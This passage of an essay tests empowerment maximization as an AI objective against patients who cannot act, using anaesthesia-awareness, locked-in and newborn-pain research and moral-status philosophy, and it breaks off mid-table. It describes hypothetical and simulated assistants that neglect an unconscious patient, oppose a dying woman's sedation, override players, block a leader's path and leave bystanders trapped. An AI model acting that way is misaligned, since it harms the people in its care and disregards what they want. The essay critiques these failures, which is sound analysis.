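- Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tested patients in ordinary practice, just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. According to Becker's ASC's *4.6% of patients under general anesthesia may remain conscious*, 4.6 per cent of 260 adults responded, or about 12 people, and almost half of those reported pain.
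- A later study in ten hospitals tested 338 adults aged 18 to 40 at the same stage, and 11 per cent responded. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) reports that responses were less common when patients received a continuous supply of anaesthetic before the tube went in.

The percentages depend on the drugs, the patients' ages and when they were tested, so none of them is the chance of being awake throughout an operation. Sanders and colleagues' figure was far below the earlier ones, and they considered it conservative.

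There is a good reason to doubt that these patients are suffering. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out that they move the free hand only when asked, whereas you would expect someone who woke during surgery to move it unprompted to raise the alarm. Perhaps they are calm or hardly aware, or perhaps the hand moves in response to any voice. The researchers in the ten-hospital study tested the last possibility by also reading out a nonsense sentence. Thirteen people responded only to the command, and four responded only to the nonsense. The difference suggests that many of the patients understood what they heard, but with so few people it is only just statistically significant.

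Asking patients afterwards doesn't settle whether they felt anything during surgery, because the drugs interfere with memory. A patient who remembers nothing may have felt nothing or may have forgotten what they felt. In the ten-hospital study, nobody remembered the commands, and only one person clearly recalled the surgery.

By leaving an aware patient able to move one hand, the cuff also raises her empowerment from 0 to up to 1 bit, like that of the man with the lamp switch. It doesn't change what she feels during the operation, including any pain.

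People who are sedated but not paralysed can also have experiences while unresponsive. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, volunteers received one of several drugs until they stopped responding, and researchers interviewed them as soon as they could. Dreams or similar experiences were reported by 4 of 11 people after propofol, 5 of 11 after sevoflurane and 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine. None of them had noticed their surroundings. The sedated man in intensive care may therefore feel nothing, or he may be having a dream unrelated to the ward.

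### How people with locked-in syndrome rate their lives

People with locked-in syndrome can report on their own lives, though slowly. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association for *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*. Respondents rated their present wellbeing on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 whose answers the researchers could use, 47 (72 per cent) gave a rating of zero or above, and the median rating in this group was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

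The sample probably makes the group look happier than it is. Only 91 people replied, and those who left questions unanswered were in more pain than the rest. Members of an association are likely to be in a stable condition and to have some company. Many also needed a helper to fill in the form, and the helper may have influenced the answers. Even if everyone who did not reply or gave incomplete answers was unhappy, the 47 happy respondents would still make up 28 per cent of those invited.

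The answers about resuscitation are harder to reconcile with contentment. 58 per cent said they would not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, including about half of those who rated themselves happy. But only 4 of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it.

People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, as Bruno and colleagues suggest, or the unhappiest may have died sooner. A follow-up study is relevant here because it went back to the same people. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75 per cent of 39 patients had a stable or better quality of life after six years, and the severity of their disability at the start did not predict it. In *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023)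 reviewed the wider literature and found that patients rate their lives more highly than relatives and caregivers assume.

The same survey gives some support to empowerment objectives, since being able to do more does seem to help. People who had recovered some speech were happier, and unhappy people were less satisfied with how much they could get around. But many people who could do very little reported good lives, and everything the researchers recorded explained only 38 per cent of the variation in wellbeing.

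People who can communicate may still not tell anyone they are in pain. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 per cent of 51 participants reported pain. Most of those in pain said they did not tell clinical staff about it.

### Pain in newborns

Newborns can cry but cannot describe what they feel, and for much of the twentieth century many doctors thought they felt no pain. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s on babies who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. It found that 77 per cent of them received a muscle relaxant either alone or with only nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. The relaxant stopped them from moving, so they could not struggle. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, says instead that many doctors withheld pain relief because they feared the risks of opiates,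 not because they had evidence that babies felt no pain.

Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues tested the practice in the mid-1980s. They gave nitrous oxide to 16 premature babies having the heart-vessel operation and added fentanyl, a strong opioid, for some of them. The babies who went without fentanyl had higher levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol for up to 24 hours, had more complications and needed more help with breathing. A second trial, with 36 newborns, found that adding the anaesthetic halothane also reduced the hormone response.

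Stress hormones can rise without any feeling of pain, so these trials did not prove that the babies were suffering. But evidence from behaviour and from the brain also suggests that babies feel pain. *Personal perspectives*, a memoir by one of the field's researchers, describes how she and a colleague developed a reliable way to score newborns' facial responses to pain. In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) scanned ten babies less than a week old while pressing a blunt point against the foot. Eighteen of the 20 brain regions that became active in adults also became active in the babies. Most of these regions also respond to things other than pain, and shared activity doesn't prove a shared feeling. But the evidence that babies feel pain is now much stronger than the old case that they do not.

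Practice changed partly for reasons outside science. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, gives much of the credit to Jill Lawson, whose premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. She made his case public at about the time Anand's results appeared. Professional opinion then changed quickly. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* describes two surveys of children's anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland. In the first, 13 per cent thought newborns did not feel pain. Seven years later, everyone who answered the second survey agreed that newborns feel pain.

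A newborn given only a muscle relaxant for surgery has an empowerment of 0 bits and is probably in severe pain. A newborn who also gets enough anaesthetic has the same score but may feel nothing.

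## What an assistant that maximizes empowerment would do for these people

Suppose an assistant on a hospital ward has a single objective, to make the total of everyone's empowerment as large as possible. Each hour it works out how many bits of influence each person has over the next hour. It adds these up over all the people and all the hours it looks ahead:

total = Σ_t Σ_i E_i(t).

E_i(t) is the empowerment of person i in hour t. The first sum runs over the T hours of the assistant's horizon, and the second over everyone on the ward, with each person given a weight of 1. Existing proposals combine this total with other goals. Du and colleagues add it to the job's ordinary rewards, and Salge and Polani treat it as secondary to a robot's main mission. Considering the total alone shows which decisions empowerment supports and which depend on those other goals.

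### An interface for a paralysed man

A paralysed man who is awake does well under this objective. A reliable switch adds 1 bit to each hour he is awake, or 5,840 bits a year at 16 waking hours a day. An engineer who would otherwise have had 6 bits an hour gives up at most 240 bits by spending a 40-hour week on nothing but the switch. The switch makes up for that in 15 days, and the assistant then has reason to look for a second switch.

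A robot can serve as the interface. Salge and Polani also propose human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot raises it by responding to the same action in the same way every time. The score doesn't depend on which response goes with which action, but a person who notices the pattern can use it to give orders. If a man can only twitch one cheek, a robot that reliably opens the curtains when he does so lets him control the curtains.

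Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) trained interfaces on a related principle in *First Contact*. Their software starts with a random rule for turning a user's signals into actions on a screen, then adjusts the rule to raise the mutual information between the signals and what happens next. It does this without knowing what the user is trying to do. They reasoned that people send clearer signals when a device responds as they expect. Twelve people steered a cursor with a distorted mouse, and one played a lunar landing game with hand gestures. The method learned a usable interface in under half an hour, but these users could all move their hands.

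The software measured signals people really sent, which matters because a useless device can score highly on capacity alone. In the comments on Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, one reader describes a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous capacity but no idea what she was choosing.

### Nursing a patient who will never wake

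Now take a man who is permanently unconscious, and suppose the assistant knows it. He needs somebody to turn him every two hours so that he doesn't get pressure sores. Say that a nurse can bring about 64 distinguishable outcomes in an ordinary hour, but only 60 in an hour when she has to turn him. Each turn costs

log2 64 − log2 60 = 0.09 bits,

or about 1.1 bits a day for 12 turns. His own score is zero whether she turns him or not, so the total is higher if she leaves him alone. If he dies of an infected sore, his score is still zero. Giving the work to a machine doesn't help him as long as the machine could be opening a door for somebody else.

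Salge and Polani propose human empowerment as a way to protect people from harm, because they think harm tends to kill a person or reduce what she can do. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path, and a robot that the laser cannot hurt chooses to stand in the beam so that she can pass. In a game they describe, a companion character kills enemies who are about to shoot the player. They also cite the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued that people suffer mentally when nothing they do makes a difference. These arguments are plausible for people who have some influence to lose. But when the simulated robot is too far away to affect what the person can do, her score is the same wherever it stands, so it has no reason to choose one place over another. The robot can never affect what the unconscious man can do, so it never has a reason to choose one place over another with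 him.

A tie-breaking rule, under which the assistant looks after people's comfort whenever the bits are equal, would rarely take effect. Salge and Polani, discussing objectives ranked in strict order, expect that some small gain on the first will always be available, so the robot would never get to the second. Here the nurse's 0.09 bits would be enough to keep the assistant from getting to comfort.

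A more practical reply is that a nursing robot's job would be nursing, with empowerment as an extra. The job would then provide all the protection, and it would cover any patient whose care somebody has written into it, provided that the designer gives that care enough weight to override everyone else's options.

Uncertainty protects more people than either of these. In the large study of covert awareness, about one in five patients diagnosed with coma or unresponsive wakefulness could follow commands on a brain scan or EEG. If an interface could give such a patient 1 bit in each of 16 hours a day, a one-in-five chance is worth 3.2 bits a day, well over the 1.1 lost by turning him. The assistant should therefore test him and keep him healthy in the meantime. The same goes for anyone who may recover, including the man under sedation in intensive care, whose infection threatens all the bits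 he would have after waking.

If the permanently unconscious man feels nothing, some people will find the assistant's answer tolerable, at least about his comfort. However, the sum gives the same answer for a patient who can still feel pain but, because of an injury, can never again do anything on purpose.

### Sedation for an operation

Consider a woman with a damaged knee who scores 4 bits in each waking hour and would go on doing so without treatment. An operation would take her to zero for 5 hours. She would then spend 100 waking hours mostly in bed, at 2 bits an hour, before settling at 6. The cost is

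5 × 4 + 100 × 2 = 220 bits,

and at 2 extra bits an hour she needs another 110 hours to earn it back. The operation breaks even after 215 waking hours, or just under two weeks. An assistant with a shorter horizon would oppose it.

Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation of their scheme for a similar reason. Their robot might stop a bullet, but it would have to look much further ahead to accept a short-term loss for a later benefit. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques that shows this failure on a small scale. An assistant in a simulated maze was supposed to help a "leader" whose rewards it did not know. The leader had to go through a narrow tunnel, where it had few places to move to, to reach a large reward at the end. The assistant got out of the way when its horizon was long enough, but with a shorter horizon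 it blocked the leader's path to keep it out of the tunnel.

A long horizon justifies the operation, but not necessarily the anaesthetic. The woman would score zero for the 5 hours whether she was anaesthetised or, like a newborn given only a muscle relaxant, paralysed and awake. If the anaesthetic also left her drowsy for an extra hour, and this lowered the sum by 2 bits, the sum would be higher if she were operated on paralysed and awake.

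The reply that harm lowers empowerment is a good one here. The premature babies who had heart surgery without fentanyl suffered more complications, and an adult who remembers being cut open may be afraid of hospitals for years. Even if such effects reduced empowerment by only 0.1 bits an hour, after 20 hours the total loss would outweigh the loss from drowsiness. So the assistant would insist on the anaesthetic for most patients. But the reply fails when pain has no lasting effects. If a drug reliably erased the memory and the body healed as well as it otherwise would, the agony would not lower the patient's total empowerment.

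### Sedation for a dying patient

Doctors sometimes sedate a dying patient until she dies because nothing milder controls her pain. Suppose she has 48 waking hours left and can still bring about four distinguishable outcomes in each hour, such as calling a nurse or changing the radio station. Her empowerment is then 2 bits an hour. Sedation reduces it to zero immediately, and without sedation it would fall to zero after 48 hours.

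| Horizon (waking hours) | Change in total from the knee operation (bits) | Change in total from sedating the dying patient (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 | −20 |
| 48 | −106 | −96 |
| 215 | 0 | −96 |
| 1,000 | +1,570 | −96 |

The last column is never positive. Giving some hours more weight than others would not change that, because sedation lowers her score in every hour up to her death. The assistant therefore opposes sedation at every horizon, without taking her pain into account.

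Her effect on other people does count towards the total. If she is restless and keeps a nurse so busy that the rest of the ward loses more than 2 bits of empowerment an hour, sedating her gives a higher total. The same would be true of a restless patient who was perfectly comfortable.

Defenders have two replies. The first is again that harm reduces what people can do, since a woman in agony can hardly use a radio. This reply accounts for any pain relief that leaves her awake. If a dose of morphine raises her empowerment from 2 bits to 3, the assistant will favor giving it to her. But the reply doesn't cover the patients for whom doctors consider sedation, whose pain lasts as long as they are conscious.

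The second reply is that a patient who can ask for sedation has it as an option, and an assistant that maximizes empowerment should preserve people's options. There is something in this. If the staff will sedate her on request, she can bring about five outcomes in an hour instead of four, and her score rises from 2 bits to log2 5, or 2.32. But the gain lasts only until she uses the option. Suppose the assistant has to decide at the start whether requests will be honoured:

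- If they will not be, she has 48 × 2 = 96 bits.
- If they will be and she never asks, she has 48 × 2.32 = 111 bits.
- If they will be and she asks in the first hour, she has 2.32 bits and then nothing.

Suppose she asks at once with probability p and otherwise never asks. Honouring requests then gives the higher total when 111 − 109p is greater than 96, or when p is below about 0.14. The assistant will therefore protect her right to sedation if the chance that she will use it is less than about one in seven. Even then it needs some way to bind itself, because breaking the promise once she asks preserves 94 bits, and if it would break the promise, the fifth outcome was never available to her.

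A baby, a patient with severe brain damage or a locked-in woman without an interface cannot ask, so the second reply covers them only if someone else is allowed to ask on their behalf, as relatives and doctors do now.

In the comments on Cannell's essay, a reader called JenniferRM raised a similar question, asking what an AI of this kind would do if she decided to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell replied that an AI working solely for her empowerment would never support her giving up, while one working for all of humanity might allow some suicides because they would barely lower total empowerment. He also argued that any properly aligned AI would prevent suicide, since suffering causes suicidal thinking and most people would rather be rid of the suffering than die. That is a fair point about someone with treatable depression. Another reader answered that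 several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the right choice.

The dying patient is in a different position from the people Cannell has in mind. She would gladly stay awake without the pain if anybody could arrange it. She isn't asking to die, but a score of zero does not distinguish sleep from death.

Cannell accepts that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people want, and he suggests that an AI should use learned human values for the short term. A patient with three days to live has no long term, so under his proposal the AI would have to rely on learned values for every decision about her.

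### What the experiments tested

Du and colleagues began with a simulated person on a grid, shut in by blocks too heavy for her to move. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she wanted to go. When four blocks surrounded her in the middle of the grid, an assistant that maximized her empowerment got her to her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer her goal, treating every cell as a possibility, failed in half of the trials, sometimes because it put a block on the goal. When it had only two possible goals to consider, including the right one, it always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average. This is good evidence that maximizing empowerment helps a person who is able to walk and is held back only by obstacles.

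Their test with human users was a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. The copilot earned a reward for landing in the right place, and in one version also a small bonus for keeping the craft in states from which it could reach many different positions. Twenty people aged 21 to 49 played 50 rounds with each version. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time without the bonus and 33 per cent with it. The paper does not mention any player with a motor impairment, and all the players had to work the thrusters quickly.

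The same study included a simulated pilot that never touches the controls, which is the closest case to a patient who cannot act. It never landed on its own, but it landed in 5.9 per cent of rounds with the ordinary copilot and in 9.7 per cent with the copilot that had the bonus.

Both copilots earned a reward for landing, which is what the idle pilot needed, so the result doesn't show that empowerment helps people who do nothing. The empowerment bonus came from trying random actions from the craft's current state and measuring how widely the final positions varied. It measured what someone could do with the craft, so it was the same for an idle pilot as for a busy one. Cannell notes in his comments that you can compute empowerment for an output channel that no agent controls and get the same answer as if one did. An assistant that used a standard model of the human body would make this mistake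 with the sedated man. It would credit him with all the movements his healthy limbs could make and might keep his path to the door clear. That error would make it less inclined to neglect him, though it still would not register his pain.

When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a landed craft has fewer places to go. One of Cannell's readers took this as a sign that empowerment is not safe to maximize. Cannell answered that the game is too short. If fuel ran out and the pilot had years of life ahead of her on the ground, landing would keep her options open. His answer holds for the woman with the bad knee, but the dying patient will have no time later to recover what she gives up.

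Myers and his colleagues tested effective empowerment on a harder version of the blocks problem and on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports that their method did better than earlier ones on the synthetic tasks and also worked in Overcooked. Neither task involves a player who cannot act.

In all these tests, the assistant had one person to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid, each with a simulated user and bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's score with its score when the assistant acted at random. The bystander scored lower with the trained assistant in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts,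 depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did more damage, lowering the bystander's score in 96 per cent of layouts when it could also freeze the bystander in place.

In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move the box at any time but learns to leave it there, because freeing the bystander never benefits the user. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission, and it is close to what happens to the man whom nobody turns.

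They also tried the obvious remedy of adding the two people's scores together. They used 110 further layouts, and in 106 of these an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. Including the bystander's score in the objective raised that score in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward and the bystander more. A trapped bystander who can walk can gain from being included, because the assistant can open up space for him to move into.

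An unconscious bystander would score zero with either a random assistant or a trained one, so by Yang and colleagues' measure, no assistant could disempower him. Their software would treat him as able to move unless someone specified that he was unconscious, because it gives every person on the grid the same moves and tries each one equally often. They point out that including bystanders requires the assistant to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic when there are many.

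None of these experiments tested a human participant with very little capacity to act. The results support empowerment for people who can make use of a cleared path or a steadier machine. For the others, the only evidence is what we can calculate from the objective itself.

### Who counts as someone to empower

The sum so far has included everyone on the ward, but an assistant out in the world would need a rule for finding the people it is supposed to help. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* suggests one. Cannell asks whether such an AI would work for all of humanity, or for animals, aliens or the dead, and answers that it depends on how broadly the AI recognizes agents. He proposes that agents are systems whose streams of actions have a high channel capacity to future states of the world. He means this definition to be broad, and many things besides humans would qualify.

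But the rule excludes the unconscious man before anyone has weighed anything. It also excludes some people the plain sum would help. The sum gives the assistant a reason to build a switch for a paralysed man who has none, but an assistant that looks only for high-capacity streams would never include him.

Cannell mentions a second definition, which he considers closely related. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Unlike the first, it includes the paralysed man, because he would start twitching his cheek on purpose if that turned on a lamp. It would probably also include a baby who learns that crying brings someone. It still excludes anyone too deeply unconscious to respond to a change.

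People who are temporarily unable to act might be safe under either rule. Cannell says an AI must track the same individual over time to estimate her future empowerment. If it recognizes agents by their whole history rather than by what they are doing at the moment, it will still count the woman under anaesthetic as an agent.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that an AI would pick up a robust concept of empowerment by itself. People learn the concept from everyday examples, he wrote, and he had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He thought it would be better to write down the formula and train the AI on it directly. Cannell replied that he had been proposing this all along, since he wants empowerment to be the AI's basic objective, not a concept it happens to learn.

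Byrnes's second objection was about how to make an AI want people to be empowered. When one person finds out that another is helpless, the thought is unpleasant. She can get rid of it by helping him, but also by not thinking about him or by deciding that he is not one of the people she has to care about. Byrnes did not see how to make an AI reliably choose to help. Cannell answered that he had made no claim about this in the essay and that connecting an objective to the right things in the world is a problem for selfish AIs too.

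That answer is true, but it gives helpless people little reassurance. A selfish AI that misidentifies itself will tend to fail at its own aims, and its designers will notice. If an altruistic AI overlooks a man who cannot move or speak, he cannot complain, so its designers may not notice.

Byrnes objected that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell largely agreed, and suggested either discounting the future the way people do or relying on learned values for the short term. Discounting would let a healthy person enjoy an expensive dinner, but it would not get the dying patient her sedation, because sedation lowers her total empowerment however little weight the assistant gives the future.

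Byrnes's second objection applies especially strongly to the rule for recognizing agents, although he was not writing about that rule. He feared that an AI might learn to exclude helpless people from its concern because their helplessness was unpleasant to think about, whereas a threshold on channel capacity would exclude them by design.

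## Whether being able to act is what makes a person matter

A threshold on channel capacity would exclude a newborn, a sedated patient and a man who is awake but cannot move. Whether that is a mistake depends on why people matter. If people have moral status because they can act, then an assistant that ignores someone who cannot act does not wrong them. Several serious moral theories do start from agency, but in these theories agency means something quite different from a channel between actions and outcomes.

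### Kantians, contractualists and Griffin

Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, hold that a being with an autonomous will, meaning one that can govern its actions by reasons, has a dignity that others must respect. Nobody may treat such a being merely as a means to something else. Many Kantians connect this will with moral responsibility. Nobody holds infants responsible for their actions, so on a strict reading infants lack this status.

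Contractualists start from relationships in which people can justify their actions to one another. They require only the capacity for such relationships, so a man alone on a desert island still has moral status. Thomas Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, covers people without that capacity by imagining a trustee for each of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trustee may reject a principle if that person could reasonably have rejected it, had she been able to understand the question. Scanlon thinks severely disabled people have reason to want whatever anyone has reason to want, as long as they can benefit from it. A trustee for a baby in surgery would reject a principle that allowed surgeons to skip the anaesthetic.

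In *On Human Rights* (2008), James Griffin argued that human rights protect normative agency, by which he meant our ability to form a picture of a good life and pursue it. This requires autonomy to choose a path, liberty so that others don't block it, and enough education and resources to make the choice a real one. He accepted that this leaves infants, people with the most severe mental disabilities and patients in a permanent vegetative state without human rights. On his view, children acquire these rights in stages as their agency develops. He rejected basing infants' rights on either their potential or their needs.

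Griffin still thought we have very serious obligations to infants and to severely impaired people, and that human rights are only one part of morality. His theory is about who can hold human rights, and it doesn't justify an assistant ignoring whether a baby is hungry.

Other writers require less for autonomy. Hirsch (2023), in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents*, describes Martha, a woman of 75 with Alzheimer's disease who can no longer name the day of the week. Martha likes taking part in research because it might help people, and she reacts aggressively when the staff won't let her. Hirsch also describes Paul, a three-year-old who makes his grandmother swear to check on his hamster every day while he is on holiday. Neither could weigh up a medical decision in the usual way, but each has a lasting concern that shapes their plans and expresses what is important to them.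 Hirsch, following the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, regards this as a simple form of autonomy that other people have a duty to support. Patients in a coma or in the last stages of Alzheimer's still don't qualify.

### Having agency and having more of it

These writers ask whether a person can reason, choose, justify herself or care, rather than how many bits of empowerment she has. Most of them treat everyone with the relevant capacity as equal. John Rawls compared this kind of equality to that of points inside a circle, where a point near the edge is as much inside as one at the centre. The healthy adult in the room scored 6 bits and the man with the unreliable cheek switch scored 0.53, but both make decisions for reasons, so on this view they matter equally.

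A few philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. Mary Anne Warren let it vary among beings that are not moral agents, but gave all moral agents the same, highest status. David DeGrazia has argued for degrees more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that ranking ordinary adults by moral status would conflict with common sense, since we do not think the most intelligent or self-aware among us matter more than the rest. Even someone who accepted such a ranking would base it on mental attributes, and there is no reason to expect those to match how many things a person can change in a room.

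The man who is awake but completely paralysed has one of the two kinds of agency without the other. He can remember his life, weigh reasons, make up his mind and resent the way people talk over him, so he has everything a Kantian looks for. But his empowerment is zero because the channel starts at his muscles, which don't work.

Philosophers argue bitterly about the moral status of people with cognitive disabilities, but according to the encyclopedia, no serious philosopher is known to think that people who cannot see, hear or use their legs have a lower moral status. Wasserman and McMahan point out in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status* that some highly rational and sensitive people cannot move at all, and that communicating with them may be a practical challenge but is hardly a conceptual one.

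Paralysis does affect which rights he can use. One of Hirsch's conditions for full autonomy is being able to exercise it. In her example, a competent patient decides to stop chemotherapy and tells the doctor. Without an interface, the paralysed man can decide but cannot tell anyone. That is a reason to build him an interface, and in the meantime to find out what he wanted before he lost the ability to speak, but not a reason to think he matters less.

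### Agency utilitarianism

Pumo's *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism* comes much closer to treating the amount of agency as what matters. It proposes that the right goal is the most choice for everyone, whether or not they have feelings. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum with an introduction by its editor, Chase Carter, who calls it extremely speculative. Pumo describes agency as a physical property of systems that tracks the causal impact of information, which sounds much like channel capacity. An agent has more agency when it has more options or when its choices have further-reaching effects.

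Pumo argues that if rescuers can save only one of two beings, they should prefer the more intelligent one, all else equal, because it will open up more possibilities for everybody. Pumo adds that they might choose the other if the more intelligent being has copies and could easily make new ones. In a hospital emergency, this reasoning would favour a brilliant engineer over a person with a severe cognitive disability, which most people would find shocking.

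Pumo would still object to adding up each patient's current bits of empowerment. On this theory, agency belongs to the whole system and depends on how its parts connect. If a person's cells were kept alive in separate boxes, each with every choice a cell can handle, no number of them would add up to the choices open to a person. Pumo also judges an agent by its potential for autonomy rather than its current autonomy. A slave designed to obey happily would have little autonomy, but her makers would have wronged her because her brain could support much more. By the same reasoning, a newborn or a man under sedation counts for what he could become able to do, but this does not protect a patient who can never recover.

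Pain is hard for such a theory to account for, and Pumo raises the problem by asking about beings with little agency but a great capacity to suffer. The reply is that suffering usually signals something the agent doesn't want, and that it destroys agency through trauma, distraction and fear, so a world with the most choice would contain far less suffering. This may well be true on the whole, but the same reply failed for the dying patient, who has few choices left to lose, and for the operation that leaves no memory.

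Pumo is consistent about this. The essay condemns factory farming for violating the animals' autonomy, treats their suffering as a sign of that wrong, and concludes that breeding animals that feel no pain would not make the practice acceptable. That conclusion is attractive, but readers who think the pain was itself a large part of the wrong will want a theory that counts it directly.

### Being able to suffer

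Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) is the most influential statement of such a theory. Singer argued that any being able to suffer or enjoy things has interests, and that equal interests deserve equal consideration no matter whose they are. A baby's pain counts as much as an equally bad pain in the surgeon operating on her, regardless of how much either of them can do about it.

Singer's view protects people more strongly from pain than from death. He thinks a being that is aware of itself as existing over time has a special interest in continuing to live, and a newborn does not yet have this awareness. Jeff McMahan similarly holds that people who care about their own future have a much stronger interest in it. On such accounts, many people with severe cognitive disabilities would have a weaker claim to life, which their families have understandably found offensive.

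Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) did much to establish the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. Regan held that a moral patient has the same inherent value as a moral agent if she is "the subject of a life". Such a subject has beliefs and desires, a memory, a sense of her own future, feelings, an ability to act in pursuit of her goals, and a welfare that can go well or badly for her. Including the ability to act could seem to exclude a man who cannot move, but Regan meant being the subject of a life as a sufficient condition for inherent value, not a necessary one. He wanted people to give newborns the benefit of the doubt, and he left open whether the permanently comatose have inherent value.

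In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch argues that when nobody knows whether a being has feelings, a realistic possibility of sentience is enough to justify proportionate precautions. Doctors making an important decision should not assume that a patient with a disorder of consciousness feels nothing, because brain scans have found signs of awareness in some patients who seemed unaware. A theory based on sentience can therefore cover people whose sentience is in doubt. But if someone will certainly never feel anything again, the theory gives no reason to care what happens to them for their own sake, except perhaps out of respect for what they once wanted.

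### The argument from marginal cases

Philosophers have a standard way of testing views that base moral status on some ability. They call it the argument from marginal cases, an unhappy name for infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. It began as an argument about animals. Researchers use chimpanzees in painful and sometimes lethal experiments, but may not do the same to human beings who understand no more than a chimpanzee does. If the ability to reason justifies the difference, it is hard to see why it protects the humans who lack it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

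1. A being has full moral status only if it can reason about how to act.
2. Some human beings cannot reason about how to act.
3. Those human beings therefore lack full moral status.
4. It would be as wrong to use them in harmful experiments as to use anyone else, so they do have full moral status.

The third claim follows from the first two and contradicts the fourth, so the four can't all be true. The same argument works against a rule that counts only beings with enough influence over what happens next. That rule would exclude many more people, including the paralysed man.

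Singer and McMahan give up part of the fourth claim. They doubt that a human being has a higher status than an animal with the same mental life. Both would rather improve the treatment of animals than worsen the treatment of disabled people, and McMahan says that traditional beliefs about animals need to change more. But he thinks some beliefs about human beings must change too. An anencephalic infant is missing most of the brain and has no capacity for consciousness. If killing such an infant is seriously wrong because of what she is, then so is killing an animal that could never be conscious, and McMahan finds that unacceptable. Griffin can accept the first three claims as long as they are about human rights, and use our other obligations to explain why the experiments are wrong.

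Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, questions the second claim. She sees no reason to assume that any human being lacks these capacities entirely. McMahan answers that the brain develops gradually and that development can stop at any point, so some people very likely never acquire them. His argument is plausible in general, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular person lacks these capacities, because an observer can easily miss abilities that someone has no way of showing.

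Most of the other replies reject the first claim and offer a different basis for moral status. The most obvious is potential, since a newborn will be able to reason in a few years. Joel Feinberg objected that the potential for an attribute does not warrant treating someone as if she already had it. Potential also leaves out people who never had the potential to reason. Matthew Liao therefore looks to the genetic basis for moral agency, which nearly every human being has, but nearly every human embryo has it too. Shelley Kagan suggests that people with severe disabilities count because they could have been rational if things had gone differently. DeGrazia replies that it is unclear why bad luck should give anyone moral status.

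Another candidate is the capacity to give and receive love, which Kittay has proposed. Many people who could never follow an argument have it. She also thinks that belonging to our species matters because human beings share a form of life, with common activities, hopes, fears and ways of knowing each other. Wasserman and McMahan ask how little participation in that form of life would be enough. They suspect that if someone without self-awareness can take part with enough help, a well-loved dog could too.

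Scanlon gives species membership a more direct role. At one point he includes all beings of a kind that is normally capable of reasoning, and at another he appeals to the "tie of birth" between human beings. An intelligent Martian who accepted the appeal to kinds would have to respect every human being, but the tie of birth would give him no reason to, since he isn't related to any of us. An AI assistant is in the same position. If the tie of birth is what protects a severely disabled person, the obligation falls on the assistant's human designers, who would have to build it into the objective.

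Cora Diamond and other philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein think it is a mistake to look for an attribute that makes a person matter. In their view, we learn how to treat human beings as we learn what a human being is. For example, we learn that people have names and that we do not eat them even when they are dead, without first checking whether they can reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more practical reply, which is to presume that every human being has full moral status and perhaps never allow that presumption to be overturned. People often underestimate those with disabilities, and a mistake would be terrible for the person misjudged. The presumption can also help make itself true. Relatives and carers report that the longer they spend with someone who seemed unable to respond, the more they learn about her interests and moods, and people develop further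 when others treat them as able to. The weakness is that perfect tests of people's abilities would remove much of the reason for the presumption, and some people would then lose its protection.

### What follows for three kinds of patient

These positions disagree less about the people in this dispute than you might expect. The table shows whether each position gives an assistant a reason to care what happens to a person for her own sake, even if she can't influence anything.

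| Basis of moral status | Newborn | Aware but completely paralysed adult | Permanently unconscious adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rational agency (strict Kantian) | No, unless through a trustee or some other duty | Yes | No, though his past wishes may bind others |
| Normative agency, for human rights only (Griffin) | Yes, through other weighty obligations | Yes | No human rights, and other obligations are possible |
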